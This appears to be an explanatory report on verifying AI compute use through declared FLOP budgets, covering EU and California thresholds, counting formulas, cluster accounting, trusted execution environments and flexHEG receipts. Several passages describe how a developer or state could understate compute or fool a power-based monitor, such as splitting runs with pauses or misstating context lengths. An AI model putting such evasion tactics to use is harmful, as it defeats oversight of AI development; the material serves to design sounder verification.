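# Verifying the compute use of AI systems through declared and attested FLOP budgets

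## What a declared FLOP budget is and why it needs checking

A declared FLOP budget is a data centre operator's statement of the most computing that a given AI workload used or will use. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training a large AI model consists mostly of such steps, and the total for one model can exceed 10^25. To verify the budget, a second party checks the operator's statement against evidence. Researchers proposed most of the methods for this in 2025 and 2026, and few have been tested at scale.

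FLOP is a quantity of operations, and FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the quantity to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to its speed. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days, and under twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a cluster performs fewer operations than it could at full speed, and this gap causes much of the difficulty of verification.

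### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them before anyone knows what the models can do. Training compute works reasonably well for this. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, no one can train a model without it, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. The largest training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues give these reasons and add that compute is an objective measure that can be verified after training. They also note that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can deliver the same capability with fewer operations. They would therefore use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it.

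Compute use can be verified after training only if someone kept evidence while the chips were running. A finished model is a file of numbers that does not include a count of the operations that produced it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first threshold, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Two other thresholds are now in force.

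In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, according to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide. General-purpose models above it are presumed to carry "systemic risk", and their providers take on extra duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, and that the Commission could raise it through a delegated act, which needs no new law. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold,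 according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, is best known for postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems. The 10^25 threshold appears to remain in force in late 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA copy). The law covers a developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, even if the run is unfinished. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Soon after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that, by outside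 estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* still gave the threshold as 10^26 in September 2026.

Both regimes start from a number that the developer works out for itself. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the threshold. SB 53 requires no equivalent notification about compute. Its mandatory transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, with summaries of risk assessments from the larger firms, but not training compute. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's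 Attorney General. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, view SB 53 more favourably, as a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own risk practices and public bodies gain the power to check what they claim. Those claims concern risks and safeguards, however, not the count of operations that decides whether a company falls under the law.

A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train could escape SB 53 by reporting 0.9 × 10^26. It might do this without falsifying a measurement, by leaving out a round of reinforcement learning or attributing it to another model. Outside analysts who estimate training compute from public facts would probably notice a tenfold understatement, but would be unlikely to notice one of twenty per cent.

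By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The state also enacted two bills in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the oversight of independent AI auditors and verification organisations, according to Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). An auditor of compute would still need records that the audited company could not have rewritten beforehand.

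### Provers, verifiers and the decision to cheat

Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, applies these terms to AI. Its prover can be a company or a government, and its verifier can be a public body or a third party.

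A regulator checking a domestic firm works within the same legal system as the firm, so it can demand documents, question staff, protect whistleblowers and go to court. It also seldom has reason to suspect that the chip maker is helping the firm lie. Rival states checking each other cannot count on any of this. The prover may be a government that controls the guards, the employees and perhaps the chip supplier, and that can silence whistleblowers. The verifier may be an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or the rival state itself, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons. Even after a violation is discovered, the verifier may be unable to tell whether a company acted alone or with its government's backing.

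Secrecy matters in both situations, but much more in the international one. The records that would support a compute declaration include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training code, which a rival could copy after seeing them. Baker and colleagues therefore want declarations to pass through technology that protects their contents. One option is a small computing cluster that both sides have physically secured, which can take in a lot of data but output only a short verdict. The parties can agree to treat a prover's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that such a refusal points to a deeper violation.

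How strict the check has to be depends on what kind of cheat the verifier expects. In 2007 the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described what they called a covert adversary: a party that will break the rules if it can get away with it, but does not want the other side to catch it. Such a party cheats only if the chance of detection is low enough. A simple calculation shows how low. Let G be the gain from a violation that stays hidden, L the loss if the verifier discovers it, and p the probability of discovery. On average, cheating pays when

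(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

A detection probability just above 10 per cent removes the incentive to underreport if the penalty is nine times the gain, but the verifier needs more than 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the penalty. A verifier may therefore be able to check only a random sample of the work, though a sample that satisfies a domestic regulator might be inadequate between rival states. A company that underreports its compute saves some paperwork and testing but risks its reputation. A state that expects a decisive strategic advantage from a secret training run has a very large gain, and its penalty may be close to nothing if it means to leave the agreement anyway. Verification does not deter such a state, although it does give warning, possibly late.

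### Four claims behind one declaration

A FLOP figure is only part of what a verifier would want to know. Baker and colleagues start from the broad goal that all large-scale AI development and deployment complies with the agreed rules, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They split this goal into four subgoals, each a claim for the verifier to confirm.

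| Claim to verify | Example of a violation | What a FLOP budget contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses of compute are accurate | The prover reports a small training run and in fact carried out a larger one | Gives a figure that must fit the declared model, data and code |
| Declared uses comply with the rules | The prover openly reports a deployment that lacked a required approval | Little, unless the rule is itself a limit on FLOP |
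| Known clusters have no undeclared uses | The prover trains a secret model on a declared cluster | Lets the verifier compare declared work with the cluster's capacity |
| No hidden clusters exist | The prover runs chips at a site it never declared | Nothing |

The four claims are designed to cover every case, so if all of them are true, no large-scale use of AI compute can have broken the rules. In practice the verifier will be less than certain of each claim, and high confidence in one does not make up for low confidence in another. A rational cheat looks for the route where detection is least likely, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues note one exception, where a prover combines several small violations, such as using some spare capacity at a declared site and a few undeclared chips elsewhere. They suggest adding margins, such as setting the threshold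 for each subgoal at half the overall threshold.

FLOP budgets help a verifier check the claims about accuracy and about undeclared uses of known clusters. Training a given model on a given amount of data takes a roughly predictable number of operations, so the verifier can question a declaration that doesn't match. To check for undeclared use, the verifier calculates how much a cluster could have computed in a month from the number and speed of its chips, subtracts the declared workloads, and asks about the remainder. Other resources would be less useful for this kind of accounting. Electricity has many uses besides AI, and algorithms and data take up so little physical space that a prover can easily hide them.

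Verifying a FLOP count mostly does not settle whether a declared use complies with the rules. A verified count of 8 × 10^25 operations shows that a model stayed under a cap of 10^26, but not whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

Hidden clusters are the more serious gap, because checking the accounts of declared sites cannot reveal an undeclared one. A prover who finds the accounting at declared sites too strict has a strong reason to move forbidden work elsewhere. Finding that work requires other methods: tracking chips after manufacture, satellite images, whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. Checking a FLOP budget is worthwhile only alongside some of these methods, and its value depends on how well they work.

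### The tools and the order of a check

Four techniques recur in nearly every proposal.

A hash commitment fixes a record without revealing it. The prover runs the record through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and gives the verifier the string. Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the string and check that it matches the one the verifier holds. Finding a different record with the same string is infeasible in practice, so the prover cannot swap the record without being detected.

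Attestation is a signed statement from a device about what it ran or recorded. The device holds a secret key that its owner cannot read, and uses this key to sign, for example, a description of the software it loaded at start-up. The signature is only as reliable as the device's resistance to tampering, and Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that existing attestation on AI chips is hackable.

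A network tap copies the traffic on a data link, so the traffic can be recorded even if the prover objects. Taps can be placed on the links between chips or at the monitored boundary, a line around a group of chips where the parties have agreed to record all traffic that crosses. The verifier does not have to trust the chips themselves, which makes taps attractive for older hardware.

Replay means rerunning a recorded computation, on equipment the verifier trusts, to see whether it gives the recorded output. Rerunning all of it would take about as much computing as the original, so the verifier reruns a sample.

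None of this is ready for use between determined rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could probably get around both the on-chip methods and the external devices until research and engineering have moved on substantially. With that caution, a complete check would run roughly as follows:

1. The prover counts the operations that each workload needs and declares a budget for it.
2. While the chips run, taps and attesting devices record what happens, and the prover commits to its inputs, outputs, code and model weights.
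3. The prover divides the work into pieces, each consisting of one input, the output computed from it and the compute this took, with fixed limits on all three.
4. The verifier accounts for data that was already inside the monitored boundary before a computation began, and for output that left in parts before it had finished.
5. The verifier adds up the declared budgets, compares the sum with what the cluster could have computed, and examines the capacity that the prover declares as unspent.
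6. The verifier picks pieces at random, replays them and compares the results with the commitments.
7. If something does not match, the verifier asks for an explanation, and may go on to a focused investigation or demand that the cluster pause.

The prover must make its commitments before the verifier draws the sample. A prover that knew which pieces the verifier would replay could keep honest records for those and invent the rest.

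## Counting the operations and setting the budget

A prover can calculate a workload's operations from either the model or the machines. The model-based count multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it processes. The machine-based count multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. The two counts draw on different records, so a verifier can check one against the other.

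### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most of its arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of numbers by the model's parameters, another name for its weights. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

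C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats. The formula fits a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The report is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and does not represent the Commission's position. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's estimate is about 6 per cent lower.

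The simple formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. The number of operations in attention depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, so the omission mattered little. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

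Attention matters more in inference, the everyday running of a finished model, because users may supply whole books or long computer programs. Inference has no backward pass. For a standard design, the cost of one token is roughly

c ≈ 2 × A + 4 × L × d × T

where c is the FLOP for that token, A is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for the token), L is the number of layers, d is the width of the attention calculation in each layer, and T is the number of tokens already in the context. For each earlier token, each layer multiplies two lists of d numbers to judge how relevant that token is, which takes 2d FLOP. It then adds a weighted list of d numbers to its result, which takes another 2d. Some models limit how far back a layer looks, and their attention costs less.

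A dense model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 100 billion parameters. Applying those parameters takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and attention takes the same amount again once the context reaches about 61,000 tokens. If a declaration gives only the number of tokens served, a FLOP estimate based on it can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

A FLOP count can be off by a factor of two because of how the measuring software defines an operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some software counts that instruction as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, as chip makers usually do when they state peak speeds. If a developer's software counts it as one and shows 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold.

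### Counting from the machines

The most that a cluster can compute is

capacity = n × R × t

where n is the number of chips, R is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s and t is the time in seconds. To allow for the time chips spend waiting, an estimate of actual use multiplies capacity by a utilization rate, U, between 0 and 1. In language-model training, U typically lies between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues.

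Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this method to a hypothetical cluster of about 3.7 million chips. Together they could perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so 100 days at 30 per cent utilization would yield about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The machine-based count should be close to the model-based one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 40 per cent, the chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In the same time, they would perform 1.9 × 10^25 at 20 per cent and 5.7 × 10^25 at 60 per cent. A verifier can count chips and check dates fairly easily, but an unverified utilization rate leaves the count uncertain by a factor of three.

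Equipment failures can't explain much of that range. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilization by only about 1 per cent. They expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure about every half hour, which would reduce utilization further.

### Number formats and sparse models

AI chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, using the formats FP32, FP16 and FP8. Halving the length typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Erben and colleagues count every operation equally whatever its format, because models trained with the same FLOP in FP32 and FP16 perform almost equally well. The format therefore has no effect on 6 × N × D, but it changes R and therefore a cluster's capacity. A verifier who assumes FP16 while the chips run FP8 will underestimate capacity by half. If the format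 is uncertain or a chip uses several formats, the cautious choice is the peak rate for the shortest format.

Operations are harder to count when a model uses very short number formats. BitNet, for example, stores each parameter in a single bit, which lets it replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the training formula might fall to about 0.16 for such a model. They obtained this figure by dividing 6 by an estimated energy saving, so it reflects energy use rather than the number of operations. It also fits poorly with their own advice to count the operations that chips actually perform.

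A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formulas should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 100 billion. A declaration that used the total would overstate the compute tenfold.

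Another kind of sparsity sets individual parameters to zero. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two parameters in each block of four are zero, and the chip can skip them. Erben and colleagues count only the operations with non-zero parameters. The machine-based estimate then needs a matching peak rate, because chip makers often advertise a separate, higher rate for sparse work. If a chip multiplies by zero instead of skipping the operation, it still uses time and energy, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the operation.

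### Model FLOP, hardware FLOP and recomputation

Model FLOP are the operations that a workload needs in principle, and hardware FLOP are those the chips carry out. The biggest routine difference between them comes from recomputation. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard some and recompute them later.

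Each count has its own utilization rate:

MFU = model FLOP / (n × R × t)

HFU = hardware FLOP / (n × R × t)

Developers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which shows how much useful work they got from their chips. To calculate it, a verifier needs to know the model and how many tokens it processed. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is easier to measure from outside, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

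They give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. If the cluster had a capacity of 3 × 10^25 over that period, its MFU was 33 per cent and its HFU 50 per cent. The declaration may be honest, but a dishonest operator could run a secret workload of 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the same chips and attribute those operations to recomputation.

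Repeating the entire forward pass once adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6 to 8, or by a third. If hardware FLOP exceed model FLOP by half, one repeated pass cannot explain the whole difference, and a verifier would have reason to ask what else the chips repeated. The declaration should therefore give both model and hardware FLOP and describe the recomputation behind the difference.

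Scher and Thiergart note that some evidence is useful even if the verifier doesn't know how efficiently the chips worked. If a small group of chips has too slow a connection to the outside to join a larger training run, the verifier can rule out that use, but this doesn't provide a FLOP count.

A prover may have reason to understate or overstate its compute use. It would understate a training run to stay below a legal threshold. It would overstate the permitted workloads on a declared cluster to hide a secret run there, so that they appear to use up the capacity. A counting rule that is cautious against one kind of cheating may make the other easier.

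### What belongs to one model's total

Developing a modern model involves many computations, including experiments, failed runs, generating data with other models and several rounds of further training. The formulas give an operation count for each, but they don't determine which ones count toward the model's total.

Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the parameters of the final model, or if it creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. The second condition covers most of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move through search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. The second condition also matters in reinforcement learning for language models,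 where a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores.

Casper and colleagues worry more about gaming. The first of their seven principles is to count all the money and compute the developer uses upstream of the final system. They would exempt open resources that already existed and work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but would have to file an itemized report that others can audit. Money and compute would have separate thresholds, because human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. Regulators would update the thresholds and standards regularly, such as every three or six months.

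The two approaches give different totals for the same project:

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | Count | Exempt if the developer can justify it |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one | Leave out, but count the teacher's inference in some cases | Count |
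| Failed runs and discarded experiments | Leave out | Count |
| Recomputation | Absent from the model-based count | Count |

Synthetic data is the hardest case. Erben and colleagues compare it to text written by people, because a developer can store it, sell it or use it to train other models. The compute behind it is also hard to trace, since a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, and an auditor who sees only the finished dataset can't tell how many were thrown away. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that excluding the compute of the teacher model, which generates the data, gives developers a reason to shift compute to it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which has a widely quoted budget of $6 million. It was trained partly on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1, but the budget excludes the compute used to train R1.

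EU practice appears closer to Casper and colleagues on this point. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model before deployment. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have an annex on what training compute to estimate and how. The total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (PPC Land). A developer who makes a smaller or compressed version of a model must also add the compute of the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

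Other exclusions leave gaps too. Erben and colleagues would let a developer skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. If the developer also left these activities out of the total, a model with 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 15 per cent in untracked activities would fall just below 10^25. For a mixture-of-experts model built from several existing models, they would count only the largest one, so a model combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources has a similar weakness, since a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released within about six months before the project began.

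The exemption for safety work is harder to defend. Erben and colleagues warn that safety training often improves a model's capabilities too, which makes it difficult to separate from capabilities work. Casper and colleagues accept the difficulty and would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can examine. The exemption may be worth the trouble in a law meant to encourage safety work, but in an agreement between rival states it seems mostly to give each side another label for compute it wants to hide.

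A verifier of a whole cluster needs a record of every workload, in addition to each model's legal total. A failed run may not count towards any model's total, but it occupied chips, and the verifier could mistake it for a secret workload if it isn't declared. The prover should therefore declare every workload in hardware FLOP and state separately which workloads it assigns to which model. Casper and colleagues' itemized report is a good basis for this declaration, even where their rules on what to count don't apply.

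### Comparing one declaration with another

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both the model-based and the machine-based estimate. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Honest estimates can differ by as much as a factor of 2, so a moderate gap is weak evidence of non-compliance. The researchers suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance, which would catch careless reporting but few deliberate attempts to stay under a threshold.

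The main text of the study combines the two estimates into one official figure using the geometric mean, while its annex uses the harmonic mean. The choice can determine whether a model exceeds the EU threshold. For estimates of 0.75 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.98 × 10^25, which is below it.

Agreement between the estimates is also weak evidence of honesty, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. If Meta had wanted to hide half of Llama's training compute, it could have declared half the tokens and half the utilization. Both formulas would then have given 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a utilization of 20 per cent would have looked unremarkable. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing documents can't detect this kind of fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the authority or a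 trusted third party access to the hardware.

They suggest three further sources of evidence. A regulator could estimate chip-hours from the energy a training run consumed. But chips seldom draw their rated power, so dividing the energy by that rating would undercount the chip-hours. In one set of measurements, an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts during training.

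Cloud companies' billing records are another source, since they already show how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. These records come from a party other than the developer, but they mostly give an upper bound on the size of a run. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies or own the data centre itself. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would often need cooperation from abroad.

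A regulator could also test the finished model. A model that performs far better than its declared compute would predict deserves a closer look. Better data or algorithms could explain the result, so the test is more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for proving a violation.

### Estimating FLOP from power use

A verifier could measure the chips while they work instead of relying on the developer's figures. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an early attempt on a single small device. The same researcher then built a larger prototype with two Nvidia V100 chips, a type developers once used to train leading models, and tried to defeat it.

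The prototype lets the verifier see readings from the system but not the code. The readings show how much power each chip draws, how often its memory is active, and how much data passes between the two chips. The original estimator took the energy used above the idle level, subtracted amounts for data movement and fixed overhead, and divided the rest by the energy used per operation. The researcher set these constants using workloads with a known FLOP count, which standard software had calculated from the sizes of the matrices.

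The test workloads imitated language-model training on random tokens. The researcher kept 88 configurations that used the chips heavily and ran each ten times. He or she then calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

With all three signals, the median error was 15.1 per cent. Power alone gave a lower error, 12.9 per cent, so an inspector might need only power meters and no access to the links between chips. A small neural network that used all the signals reduced the error to 10.4 per cent.

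The researcher then acted as a cheating developer, who could change the workload but not tamper with the readings, and who could spend at most twice the usual chip-hours. Five strategies had very different results:

- Three pauses of six seconds each made the monitor record one training run as four. The monitor closed a workload after three consecutive readings below 5 per cent activity, taken 1.5 seconds apart.
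- Very short pauses after every training step did not fool it.
- Limiting the chips' power had little effect on the estimate.
- Unusual numbers of attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention step, caused large errors at the extremes.
- Processing unusually large batches of text at once was the most effective way to distort the estimate.

Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41 per cent too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 0.94 × 10^25. The neural network version of the estimator was the most accurate on honest workloads but also the easiest to fool.

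These first results are useful, but they come from two old chips in one workstation, and the same person played both attacker and defender. An outside team might find better attacks. Every test also used FP16, the shortest format available to the researcher on the V100. On newer chips a developer could switch to FP8, which would probably use less energy per operation and cause an estimator calibrated on FP16 to undercount the operations. Splitting a run with pauses looks easier to counter, since a verifier can add up all the operations a cluster performs in a month without deciding where each workload begins and ends.

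### An illustrative budget for 100,000 chips

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so its daily capacity is

100,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP.

The operator declares that it uses 35 per cent of this, or 3.02 × 10^24 FLOP, to serve a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that corresponds to about 15.1 trillion tokens a day, if contexts are short enough for attention to be negligible. With the 80-layer model described earlier, longer contexts reduce the number considerably:

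| Average context | FLOP per token | Tokens a day for 35% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 2.0 × 10^11 | 15.1 trillion |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.3 × 10^11 | 13.0 trillion |
| 100,000 tokens | 5.3 × 10^11 | 5.7 trillion |

The tokens include both those the model reads and those it writes. All these figures are in model FLOP. The other 65 per cent of capacity may have gone unused while the chips waited, or may have been used for work the operator has not declared.

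An operator could exploit the attention term by serving 5.7 trillion tokens with very short contexts while declaring an average context of 100,000 tokens. The real work would take 13 per cent of capacity, and the false declaration would hide the use of another 22 per cent, or about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP a day. That is enough for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP in less than six days. A verifier who checked only the token count would find nothing wrong, because the count would be correct.

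A usable budget has to state the model's active parameters, layers and width, the number of tokens, the distribution of context lengths, the number format, the chips, the hours and any recomputation. For a training run, the prover can calculate most of this in advance. Erben and colleagues expect developers to know their final configuration at least a few days before training starts. User demand is harder to predict, so an inference budget needs some headroom or frequent revision.

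Headroom should be small, because a budget is a maximum and the prover can use the spare part for other computation. On this cluster, 1 per cent of capacity is 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is more than three times the EU's threshold.

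## Recording evidence the prover cannot alter later

Records that an operator cannot later alter can come from the AI chips themselves, from an extra processor sealed in beside each chip, or from devices on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside.

| Source of evidence | What it establishes | What the verifier has to trust | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with a trusted execution environment | Which software a chip loaded | The chip maker and its secret keys | On the market |
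| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) | An upper limit on the operations behind a result | The extra processor, its enclosure and its count of operations | Mostly at the design stage |
| Network taps | Which data crossed the monitored boundary, and when | Its own hashing device, simple optical parts and the guards around the site | Parts on the market, complete system not yet built |

### Chips that attest to their own work

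A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a chip that runs a program while keeping the computer's owner from reading its data. Google, Microsoft and Tencent already rent out machines with this protection to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how such a chip produces evidence of what it runs:

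1. At start-up, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and adds the hash to a tamper-evident register.
2. While the program runs, the chip encrypts data before sending it to memory, with a key that no software on the machine can read.
3. On request, the chip puts the contents of the register into a report and signs it with an attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the chip vendor's root certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected.

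Nvidia's H100 signs reports of its own, so a verifier can check the AI chip as well as the ordinary processor that manages it.

A report of this kind identifies the software but not how long it ran or how much data it processed. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are trying to extend the evidence to whole training runs. *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research funder ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the approach. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software present at the start, and a further key signs any code or data that the machine loads later. An auditor with the complete logs could work out the FLOP from the size of the model and the number of tokens. The signatures make it hard to invent a log, but the developer could still run other work on the same chips without logging it.

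Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own chips. In April 2025 Nvidia's version covered only a single server, far too little to train a large model. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that support on AI chips was still less mature than on ordinary processors but was gaining ground. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have built private AI services on TEEs, so companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the remaining problems.

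Physical access gives rival states another reason for doubt. The prover keeps the chips in its own building for years, and anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can use it to sign false reports. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

The verifier must also trust the vendor, because a valid signature shows only that the vendor vouches for the key. A government with enough influence over the vendor could have it certify a key held in an ordinary computer, and reports signed with that key would pass every check. If the United States inspected a data centre full of Chinese chips, it would depend on certificates from a company under Beijing's authority. China would have the same problem with Nvidia chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine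 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or their own.

Joint control of the keys would not solve this, because neither side could be sure what the chip does. Researchers have built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The flaw adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit.

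### FLOP receipts from sealed processors

FlexHEG would place a second, much simpler chip next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the second chip a guarantee processor and proposes an open-source design so that every party can examine it. In the version best suited to counting FLOP, all data entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, which counts the AI chip's operations and attaches a "receipt" to the data it sends on.

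Keeping a full record of every computation would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte a second. A receipt contains only a list of the chips that may have contributed to a result, with a FLOP count for each:

1. Each AI chip powers off for long enough to lose its stored data. When it restarts, its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets the count to zero.
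2. The processor raises this count as its own chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor puts its entire list in front of the data.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are missing from its own list. If a session is in both lists, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A, which performs 500 more.

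| Event | List at A | List at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A performs 500 FLOP | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's list adds up to the correct total, 3,500 FLOP. If each processor had kept only a single total, B would have reported 3,000 and A would have added that to its own 2,000. The final figure would have been 5,500 because A's first 2,000 operations would have been counted twice.

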